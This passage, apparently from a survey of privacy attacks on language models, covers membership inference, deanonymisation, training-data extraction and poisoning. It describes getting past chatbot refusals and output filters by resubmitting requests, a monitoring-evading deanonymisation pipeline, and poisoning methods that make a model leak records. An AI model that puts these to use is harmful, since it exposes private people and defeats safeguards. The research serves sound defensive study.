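Zaree and colleagues also used MIMIR, the test collection that Duan and colleagues released from their Pile experiments. This should be a fairer test, but even the simplest attack scored much higher on it than it had for Duan and colleagues. The table gives this attack's AUC. Zaree and colleagues used perplexity and Duan and colleagues used loss, but both measures rank texts in the same order. For the middle column, Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training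 data.

| Source of texts | Duan and colleagues, ordinary non-members | Duan and colleagues, low-overlap non-members | Zaree and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.64 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.70 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.66 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.878 | 0.88 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.574 | 0.54 |

The first two columns are for models with 12 billion parameters and the last is for 6.9 billion, but Duan and colleagues' scores for those two sizes are almost identical. The most likely explanation is that Zaree and colleagues used non-members chosen for low overlap, which are easier to tell apart from members. Duan and colleagues warned that this selection departs from the standard membership game.

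AttenMIA beat the simple attack on the same texts, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71 on general web pages, but at a 1% false-positive rate it found at most 7.4% of the members there. Attention may carry some extra information about membership, but measuring how much would require a test with randomly chosen non-members and a blind baseline. The new method *Gap-K%* (2026) was also tested partly on WikiMIA, so its scores there need the same caution.

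### Why fine-tuning data is easier to detect

Much of the older evidence that membership inference works on language models comes from fine-tuned models. Duan and colleagues note that those studies often trained for more than ten epochs. Fine-tuning sets are also small, so each record has a larger influence on the weights. Fine-tuning comes last, so no long training on later text follows to weaken that influence.

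The attacker may also have an almost ideal reference model. If a hospital fine-tunes a public model on patients' letters, anyone can download the original and compare its loss on a letter with that of the hospital's version. The two models share the same pretraining, so a large drop in loss most likely comes from the fine-tuning data. Training on similar letters could also cause the drop, because fine-tuning lowers the loss on the whole genre. A careful attacker would therefore also measure the drop on comparable letters that the hospital can't have used.

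### Use as evidence in copyright disputes

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her book might offer a membership test as proof. The test is convincing only if its false-positive rate is known, meaning the chance that it would wrongly flag a model that never trained on the book. Measuring this rate directly would require copies of the model trained without the book, which usually only the developer could make. If the author uses other books for comparison, such as ones published after the model's release, she reintroduces the bias that Das and colleagues found. They conclude that current attacks on these models are unreliable. Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr state their position in the title of a 2024 paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, which is cited in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple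 N-Gram Coverage* (2025).

Exact membership is also a poor match for what a court may want to know. A book that was never in the training data can share many passages with reviews and quotations that were. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes this kind of overlap in web text generally. Conversely, a reworded copy keeps the content of the original but no longer matches its text.

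Combining many texts makes the signal much stronger. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the attacks work on large language models, but only on long documents or collections. If scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.55 means members and non-members differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. Averaging 100 independent passages multiplies that gap by 10 and raises the AUC to about 0.90. A publisher with thousands of articles therefore has a better case than a writer with one. But averaging strengthens differences in date or style just as much, so the comparison texts must be matched even more carefully.

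A publisher can set up a membership test with a known false-positive rate before putting a document online. It could write 1,000 random versions of one sentence, publish one chosen at random and keep the rest secret. A model that wasn't trained on the document would have exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the published version the lowest loss, because the choice was random. The test can easily miss real training, however, since one sentence leaves little trace, and it can't help with books already in print. The developer's own records, or long passages that the model reproduces word for word, would usually be stronger evidence.

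### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

An attacker who can add data to a training set can make someone else's record easier to detect. Suppose a model that classifies messages gives the right label for one message a probability of 0.95 if it trained on that message and 0.90 if it didn't. The losses, 0.05 and 0.11, are too close to tell apart reliably. The attacker then adds four copies of the message with a wrong label. If the real message is also in the training set, there is one right label and four wrong ones, so a model that fits its data closely gives the right label a probability of about 0.2. If the real message is absent, the probability might fall to 0.01. The losses are then 1.6 and 4.6, which are much easier to tell apart.

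Truth Serum, an attack that Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues published in 2022, uses this principle. The poison makes the model depend much more on whether one particular record is present, without putting any private information into the model. The attacker needs to know the record in advance and get the copies past any filter. Zaree and colleagues note that the method also requires dozens of reference models, and they cite two later attacks that combine poisoning with only the model's outputs.

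In a privacy backdoor, the attacker alters a pretrained model's weights so that it has an unusually high loss on the records they want to check, then publishes it for others to fine-tune. If a company's fine-tuning data includes one of these records, the model's loss on that record drops sharply. Otherwise, it stays high. The attacker only needs to query the fine-tuned model. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, this one doesn't have to survive fine-tuning, because the drop in loss indicates that the record was in the training data.

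### The limit set by differential privacy

Removing duplicates from the training data takes little effort, but the evidence that it works as a defence is mixed. Duan and colleagues found that it made attacks less successful, while Zaree and colleagues found that it changed the AUC by at most 0.03. Neither result guarantees protection against a better attack.

Differential privacy does. It requires that training with or without any one record gives nearly the same chance of every possible result:

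P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record) + δ

The numbers ε and δ set how strict the guarantee is, and smaller values are stricter. One possible result is that an attacker examines the model and declares the record a member. With the record present, the probability of this is the true-positive rate. Without it, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

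With ε = 1, δ close to 0 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can identify at most 2.718 × 0.1% ≈ 0.27% of members. The limit applies even to attacks nobody has invented yet and to attackers who can see the weights. It also holds if other people have poisoned the rest of the data, because the definition of differential privacy covers every possible set of other records. With a looser guarantee of ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula sets no limit at this false-positive rate, although the actual leak may be far smaller.

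To provide the guarantee, developers usually compute the gradient for each training example separately, shrink any gradient above a set size, and add random noise to the total before updating the weights. Both steps make the model worse, because shrinking limits what the model can learn from unusual examples and the noise partly hides patterns that many examples share. Larger batches spread the noise over more examples but need more computation. Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because the guarantee stops the model from reliably learning a fact that appears in only one record.

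The differential privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If the same letter appears five times and each copy counts separately, the limit for the letter as a whole uses 5ε. With ε = 1, this raises the cap on the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 0.27% to about 15%, because e^5 is about 148. Deduplication helps, but it may miss a paraphrase. Duan and colleagues give the example of a product's launch date, which stays confidential however someone words it. They point out that standard differential privacy doesn't automatically protect the date if it also appears in reworded copies.

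## Inferring personal attributes from text

Researchers use the term "attribute inference" for two different attacks. In one, the attacker works out a missing detail in a record that a model trained on. In the other, the attacker gives a model some text and asks for facts about the text's author, who need not appear in the training data.

### A missing detail in a training record

Suppose a clinic trains a model on patients' records, and an attacker knows one patient's age, postcode and medication but not the diagnosis. The attacker can complete the record with each possible diagnosis and choose the version on which the model has the lowest loss. The method resembles membership inference, except that the attacker already knows the patient is in the data.

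An attacker can guess a personal attribute correctly even if the model leaked nothing. If 90% of people who take a medication have the same illness, anyone who knows this can guess a user's illness with 90% accuracy without the model. Statisticians call this imputation, which means filling in missing values from general patterns. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) found that earlier attacks revealed no more than imputation did with the same knowledge of the population. Black-box attacks rarely did better, but new white-box attacks reliably identified some records whose sensitive value imputation would have missed.

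### How weak clues combine

When an attacker supplies the text, the model applies general knowledge to the evidence in it. For example, an invented forum post might read, "Sat my Highers the year the trams finally started running. I still miss the last one home after every show in August."

The post doesn't state the author's city or age, but its details suggest both. Highers are Scottish school exams, Edinburgh has Scotland's only tram system, and the city holds a huge arts festival every August. The trams opened in 2014, and most pupils take Highers at 16 or 17, so the author is probably 28 or 29 in 2026.

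Each clue multiplies the odds. Suppose 1 in 500 of the forum's users lives in Edinburgh, and that those users are 100 times as likely as others to mention Highers. Among people who mention Highers, suppose they are 20 times as likely to mention trams, and among people who mention both, 5 times as likely to mention shows in August. Then

odds = (1 ÷ 499) × 100 × 20 × 5 ≈ 20

Odds of 20 to 1 mean a probability of about 95%. The strongest clue, the mention of Highers, would give only 17% on its own. A model doesn't need to do this calculation explicitly, because its training text connects these words with each other and with the city.

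### The 2023 Reddit study

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, measured how well language models infer personal attributes from real people's writing. They sampled 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, using forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. They read the profiles and labelled up to eight attributes for each: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. After dropping uncertain labels, they had 1,066. They gave the comments to nine models and asked for three guesses per attribute, in order of likelihood.

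GPT-4 was the most accurate model. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. First-guess accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers often have to turn this way. Larger models were generally more accurate. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 51% and the largest 66%.

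Labelling took the researchers 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, so it was roughly 240 times as fast at about a hundredth of the cost. Part of the speed came from sending eight requests at a time, which an attacker can also do.

These accuracy figures measure agreement with the researchers' own judgements, since nobody asked the Reddit users to confirm their attributes. The labellers had more information than the models, because they could see the forum names and search the web. A guess at an exact age counted as correct if it was within five years. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the results. When Staab and colleagues gave most of the models the start of longer comments, the models could complete only a few widely copied items, such as jokes and web links.

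An attacker can also get new text from the target by talking to them. The researchers simulated a friendly chatbot that secretly steered conversations to find out a user's age, sex and location. It guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. However, GPT-4 also played the users, so this is weak evidence about how real people would respond.

### From attributes to names

Newer profiling systems have similar reported accuracy. Khan, He and colleagues' *GraphProfiler* (2026) correctly inferred 86.7% of attributes on SynthPAI, a public test set. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) introduced SynthPAI, which has 300 invented profiles and 7,823 comments. The result is hard to compare with GPT-4's 85.5% because explicit clues were removed from SynthPAI's comments (*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, 2025). GraphProfiler also cites the posts behind over 98%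 of its predictions, which could help users delete only the posts that reveal personal attributes.

More importantly, models can now identify a person by name from a set of attributes. For example, a city of 500,000 people has about 250,000 women, perhaps 4,000 of them of a given age. If 1 in 200 of those has a particular job, only about 20 women fit the description, and a hobby or a former employer may single one out.

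Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the whole process. In one test, they started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had linked their accounts publicly, so the researchers knew the right answers, and they removed names and links from the forum accounts before the attack. The attack had four steps:

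1. A language model summarised what each account revealed about its owner.
2. A search compared embeddings of the summaries and kept the 100 closest candidates.
3. One model picked the likeliest candidate or none, and a stronger model checked the choice.
4. The attack reported a match only if the stronger model's confidence was above a threshold.

Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the share of matchable people whom the attack correctly matches. At 99% precision, the attack's recall was 45.1%, compared with 4.4% for the embedding search alone and 0.1% for an older statistical method. At 90% precision, recall fell gradually as the pool of candidates grew, from 68.3% with 1,000 to 55.2% with 89,000.

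Everyone in this test had an account in the pool, so precision might be lower in practice. Suppose an attack finds the right account for 45% of people who have one, and reports a wrong account for 0.5% of all the people it looks for. If everyone has an account, its precision is 99%. If only 100 people in 10,000 have one, it reports 45 right accounts and 50 wrong ones, so its precision is 47%.

An attacker can reduce false matches by raising the confidence threshold. From a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that an attack could identify 9% of matchable people at 90% precision, even if only 1 person in 10,000 had a match. That would mean about one false match per million people. Their test had only 5,000 people without a match, too few to measure such a low error rate.

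An agent with web search was also given descriptions of 338 Hacker News users and looked for each person anywhere online. It correctly named 226, a recall of 67% at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 per person. All the users had linked to their real identities, so recall would probably be lower for people who try to stay anonymous.

Attacks have also worked on text that a company had anonymised for publication. Anthropic released 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, partly redacted to protect the participants. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports identifying 6 of 24 scientists by matching their accounts of their projects to published papers. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33. Both counts depend on the researchers' judgement, because the dataset doesn't include the real names.

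Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by generating 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They tested 15 setups of current models, most with web search, and the five best each identified 47–48% of the people. Three open models identified 15–28% without searching, using what they had learned in training. An attacker could also use the models' own confidence ratings to select answers. In six setups, keeping only high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. These people had all publicised themselves, so the results don't show what share of the general public a model could identify.

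### Why removing names is not enough

Most anonymisation tools look for and mask names, places, dates and similar items. In the invented post, such a tool might remove "August" but leave the exams and the trams. The probability of Edinburgh would then fall only from 95% to 80%.

Staab and colleagues used a commercial Microsoft tool to mask every location, organisation, date, age and number it detected in their dataset of Reddit comments. GPT-4 still got the commenter's location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Masking worked best where the text stated an attribute directly. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the labels the researchers had rated easiest, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest.

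Web search helps models identify people from the details that remain after names are removed. Wen and Li masked names in 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. Kimi K3, an open model, still identified 85.3% of the subjects, down from 97.2% before masking. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy across 12 setups from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some reasoning models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. False details also make the text less useful as a source of information.

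### Rewriting text with a model

A language model can also find and remove the clues that masking misses. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) presents a method in which one model guesses a writer's attributes from their text and explains its reasoning, and another rewrites the passages that revealed them. The process repeats until the guesses fail or a set number of rounds is over.

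On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 could infer 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments, 66.3% after Microsoft's tool had masked them and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. Precise facts were easier to hide than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could infer 1.3% of cities but 46.1% of countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the readability of the rewritten text at 0.89 and the masked text at 0.38. The score for preserving meaning fell from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three. GPT-4 both rewrote the text and carried out the final attack in these tests, and the researchers warn that the method offers no guarantee against a stronger model.

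In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested several anonymization methods against agents with web search. They used 53 of the Anthropic interviews, chosen because an earlier attack had apparently identified the speaker. Their method, AURA, has a model with web search look for unusual details that could identify the person, then replaces only the risky passages. To measure how useful the anonymized interviews remained, they paired facts about each speaker's background with facts about what the speaker said, and checked how many of these pairs a model could still recover.

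| Method | Speakers identified by GPT-5.4-mini, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar items | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting (Staab and colleagues) | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with an open Qwen model | 7 | 76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 | 10 | 59.3% |
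| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |

The detailed instructions also told the model what to preserve, which may be why they protected speakers less than the brief ones. Much of AURA's privacy advantage seems to come from looking for unusual details. When Li and colleagues limited AURA to the same eight attributes as repeated rewriting, the two methods gave similar protection, although AURA still kept more useful information. With only 53 interviews, small differences in the middle column could be due to chance.

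Differentially private rewriting replaces words at random, and the privacy parameter ε here applies to each token separately. At ε = 10, it stopped every attack but destroyed all the useful information. At ε = 140, the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, since e^140 is about 10^61.

### Is it a vulnerability?

Inferring attributes from supplied text arguably misuses a capability rather than exploiting a vulnerability. The model does what its user asks and reveals nothing that its developer wanted to keep secret, and the person harmed is a third party. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, and that models mainly make the work cheaper. The ability also has legitimate uses. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference about users as both central to personalisation and a privacy risk.

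General training gives language models the ability to infer personal attributes from text, whether or not the developer wants it. Older profiling programs needed labelled examples for each attribute. GPT-4 had no such training, yet it correctly classified the sex of 90.2% of a sample of Twitter users, while the best program in a 2018 competition scored 82.2% on a similar test. A developer probably couldn't remove the ability without removing knowledge of places, dialects and customs that the model needs for ordinary tasks. That makes it inherent to the model, even if "vulnerability" is a poor name for it. Websites can limit bulk downloads and publishers can rewrite sensitive text, but a model provider can do little except refuse requests or monitor for misuse.

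Model refusals and system prompts both offer limited protection. In 2023, the models that Staab and colleagues tested refused between 0% and 10.7% of requests, depending on the provider. Wen and Li added a system prompt that told models not to identify anyone, which cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. With that prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, but its searches still found the right name for 62% of the interviews. Across all the models, 58% of the answers that withheld a name still described the person in detail, including their job or employer. Llama 4 Maverick largely did not follow the instruction, and its accuracy rose slightly.

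Lermen and colleagues doubt that monitoring can stop these attacks, because an attacker can split the work into summaries, searches and rankings that each look harmless. Providers also cannot monitor a model that someone has downloaded. In Wen and Li's tests, two of the five most accurate setups used models with published weights.

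## Extracting training data

In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to output text it was trained on. This can reveal text the attacker has never seen, whereas a membership test can only check text the attacker already has.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) distinguish extraction from memorisation in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. A model has memorised a text if someone could reconstruct it from the model by any means, while extraction means the model actually outputs the text. If a model outputs a long, distinctive passage from its training data, the weights must contain that passage in some form. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model has not memorised the passage, because a different prompt might have worked.

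### Measuring memorisation

Most studies measure discoverable extraction. The tester takes a 100-token passage from a training text and gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix). The model continues the text, choosing the most likely token each time. If its first 50 tokens exactly match the rest of the passage (the suffix), the passage counts as extractable. This method requires the training text, so it suits developers and auditors better than attackers. But an attacker may know part of a passage, such as the standard wording before a number on a form.

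Other tests measure what an attacker can get without the true prefix. The tester gives the model unrelated prompts and searches known web text for long exact matches with the output. This is closer to a real attack, but it misses any memorized text that the prompts don't bring out.

Always choosing the most likely token can also miss memorised text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the open model Pythia 12B. The model got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right, but the correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so the output diverged from the original. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step instead gave a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

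Hayes and colleagues therefore measure how many samples an attacker needs for a given chance of success. The probability of a suffix is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prefix and the correct tokens before it. Suppose a 50-token suffix has a total probability of 0.001. The average token probability, calculated as a geometric mean, is

0.001^(1/50) ≈ 0.87

Each sample fails with probability 0.999, so the number of samples that gives a 50% chance of at least one success is

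n = log(1 − 0.5) / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 693

A 90% chance of generating the suffix at least once takes about 2,300 samples. Testers can calculate this chance without sampling, because one pass of the model over the passage gives the probability of every token. An attacker who doesn't know the suffix has to draw the samples and then recognise the right one. Recognising it is feasible for something like a card number, which the attacker can check elsewhere.

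Small changes in token probability greatly affect how often a model copies text exactly. With an average token probability of 0.99, a 50-token suffix appears in about 61% of samples. At 0.90, it appears in only 0.5%. The model may still produce a close copy, which a test for exact matches would miss. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that 1.42% of Wikipedia sequences were extractable from the open model OLMo 2 32B under exact matching, and 2.57% when the test allowed small differences. For some sequences, the estimated risk rose from zero to over 85%.

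### Generating text and ranking it

An attacker who doesn't know what a model has memorised can have it generate a lot of text, then look for the parts that came from its training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues introduced this two-step attack in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), using OpenAI's early model GPT-2.

The attacker first samples many texts from the model. Most will be new combinations of words, so the attacker then ranks the texts by how unusually likely they are. As in membership inference, this means comparing each text's loss with a baseline, such as its loss under a second model.

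Text that only the target model can predict, such as a stranger's contact details, ranks above text that any model can predict, such as a standard software licence. The attacker then checks the top results by hand or with a web search.

The 2021 study extracted hundreds of memorised sequences, according to *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026). The attack can't easily target one person, because it finds whatever the model is most likely to output.

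### Model size, repetition and prefix length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found that testers could extract more training text when the model was larger, when the text appeared more often in the training data, and when the prompt contained a longer prefix. Model size and repetition affect how much a model stores, while a longer prefix only gives the model more information about which passage should come next.

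Longer prefixes can extract much more text. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, using 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% using 800-token prefixes. A low result with short prefixes therefore doesn't show that a model has memorised little of a book. *Beloved* also illustrates the effect of repetition, since the seven largest models in the study had all memorised the same two parts, both containing famous quotations that many websites repeat.

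These patterns have exceptions. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites a study in which prompting with shorter prefixes tended to extract more training data. A larger model may also memorise less of a particular book than a smaller one, even if it memorises more text overall.

### ChatGPT in 2023

Chatbots are harder to test than freshly pretrained models because instruction tuning teaches them to answer a prompt rather than continue it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got around this with ChatGPT 3.5 by using a repetitive request unrelated to the text they recovered, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot stopped following its usual pattern and produced memorised passages.

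OpenAI had not published its training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared the output with a large collection of text that the company had probably used. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, which are very unlikely by chance. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters. The attack worked on early versions of ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a chatbot can retain training text that it doesn't reveal in normal use.

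### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested how much text 14 open-weight models had memorised from 200 books in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and tested a 100-token passage at every step. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, given the first half, had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the second half exactly.

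Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, and for most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text was extractable. But about 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was extractable from the same model. The table shows how much of that book and of *Sandman Slim* was extractable at stricter thresholds. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

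| Model | Book | At least 1% chance | At least 10% chance | At least 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

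All three models had trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data doesn't determine how much of the book a model memorises. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of similar size.

To check for false positives, the researchers tested Llama models on books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold. In the book for which they give figures, all the remaining passages had probabilities below 10^−13%.

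Extracting passages one at a time requires supplying about half of the book as prefixes, which makes it a poor way to pirate a novel. The researchers therefore also tried to recover *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B using only the book's first few words. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, and fed the model's output back to it as the next prompt. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, their program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested.

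### Books in commercial models

Commercial services give users less control over how the model chooses tokens, and they add refusals and output filters. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of these services in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the model succeeded, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book's text.

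Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers resubmitted the request with random variations until each model complied. They also adjusted the settings for each model to avoid its output filters. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, count as recovered text. The cost covers the requests to continue, not the attempts to get past the first refusal.

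| Model | Share of book recovered | Attempts to get past the refusal | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 821 words | $1.37 |

The study doesn't show which model memorises most, because the settings differed and each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, so the model's low score is at least partly due to its safeguards.

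*Harry Potter* was also an unusually favourable case. The researchers chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well, and even then most experiments recovered 10% or less. They recovered over 94% of four books from Claude: *Harry Potter*, George Orwell's *1984*, and two that are out of copyright in the US, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that they got from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue its opening.

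The researchers told the four companies about the results and waited 90 days before publishing. When that period ended in December 2025, the method still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four systems, and the study doesn't show how much the newer models have memorised.

Fine-tuning can also make a model output text that its safeguards normally suppress. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, as a writing assistant might. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The prompts described the content but included none of the books' text.

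Fine-tuning the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels made them reproduce books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Public-domain books had a similar effect, while synthetic text had a much weaker one. Most likely, the models had already memorised the books during pretraining, and fine-tuning on real books made them continue text from memory again. A company that offers fine-tuning to customers therefore can't rely on the original model's refusals.

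### Poisoning that exposes unseen records

An attacker who can influence training may be able to make a model memorise someone else's secret. The Truth Serum membership inference attack requires the attacker to already know the record. Loss Landscape Poisoning, which Al Mamun and colleagues introduced in June 2026, requires the attacker to know only the record's format and the text before the secret.

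Suppose a company trains a model on staff records, and an attacker wants one employee's nine-digit identity number. The attacker adds decoy records with the same name and wording but random numbers, and arranges for training to make the model less likely to produce those numbers, while the real record makes it more likely to produce the true one. Since the model can't treat all the numbers as roughly equally plausible, it memorises the true one as an exception. After training, the attacker gives the model the start of the record and lets it fill in the number.

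In the direct version, the attacker controls part of the training process and reverses the usual weight update for the decoys. This is realistic in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model on their own data. An attacker who can only supply data instead uses a similar model to find a short string to place before each decoy. Ordinary training on the string and decoy together then shifts the weights in roughly the direction that makes the decoy number less likely when the string is absent.

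Al Mamun and colleagues planted 100 made-up secrets in the training data and used 100 decoys for each. The table shows how many secrets the model then had a more than 50% chance of producing, which gives an attacker at least a 75% chance of extracting each of those secrets in two tries.

| Model | No poison | Poisoned data only | Direct control of training | One malicious party in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
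| DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) | 0 | 54 | 99 | 85 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 1 | 76 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 83 |

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general tests, so a developer would probably not notice the attack from those scores. But the conditions favoured the attacker. Outside the federated tests, the models trained on the data 20 times, which makes memorisation much easier than a single pass. The data-only attacker also had a model with the same architecture as the target. In a test on GPT-2 Small, 50 decoys had little effect and 500 or more weakened the attack, so an attacker who can't test the attack first may choose the wrong number.

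The paper also claims to bypass differential privacy with a variant of the attack that tries many candidate numbers and looks for one whose loss rises sharply when a few digits change. In the reported results, the true number ranked first only when ε was infinite, so there was no privacy guarantee to bypass. At ε = 10, it was somewhere in the top 100 candidates, and the model's loss was about seven times as high as in the run with the least noise. The experiment shows that a tiny amount of noise offers little protection, but it doesn't show that a meaningful guarantee fails.

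### Deduplication, output filters and unlearning

Removing duplicates before training reduces one of the main causes of memorisation, and Cooper and colleagues list it among the choices that significantly affect how much a model memorises. But removing only whole duplicate documents misses passages that many different documents quote. Phi-4, a model in their study, had not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it had memorised Bible verses and part of a speech by Barack Obama that appeared in one such book.

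Deduplication also doesn't help if developers train on the same data many times. In the poisoning experiments, a clean GPT-2 Medium gave 15 of the 100 secrets a probability above 10% after 20 passes over the data. Deduplication is still worth doing because it doesn't require a list of secrets and it changes what the model stores. However, it doesn't guarantee that a particular record is safe.

An output filter compares the model's answer with protected text and blocks the answer if it matches. Gemini's filter interrupted some of the early runs by Ahmed and colleagues, but they found settings that avoided it. They could often make hundreds of requests to a model without triggering any filter. A filter that looks for exact matches will miss a copy with a few changed words, while a looser one will block more legitimate quotations.

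The operator also needs to know which text to protect. It is practical to identify well-known books, but much harder to find every private phone number in a web-sized dataset. If a filter covers the whole training set, an attacker learns from a blocked answer that the text was in the training data. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

Unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular texts from a trained model. Retraining without those texts is the most reliable method, but it can take as much computation as the original training. Less demanding methods adjust the existing weights, for instance by training the model to have a high loss on the unwanted text. It is hard to check whether this has erased the text or only stopped the model from producing it in response to certain prompts.

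The studies of books show that a simple check could be misleading. GPT-4.1 produced more text when the researchers started from other chapters, and fine-tuning made models reproduce passages that they did not normally output. Neither study tested unlearning, but a developer who wants to verify it should try prompts from other chapters, fine-tuning and longer prefixes. Other copies of the text can also undermine unlearning if the developer removes the influence of only one.

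Some methods try to prevent a pretrained model from outputting memorised text without changing the model itself. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) takes this approach, which avoids expensive retraining. It may help a company that hosts its own model, but the original weights still contain the memorised text.

### Court rulings on copies in the weights

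If a model has memorised a copyrighted work, its weights may legally count as a copy even if nobody extracts the work. Courts in Munich and London ruled differently on this question in November 2025.

In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that both sides agreed had been used for training. As the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, simple questions about a song were enough to make the model reproduce its lyrics. The court considered the texts too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It concluded that the weights contained the lyrics in a fixed form and rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific data inside the model.

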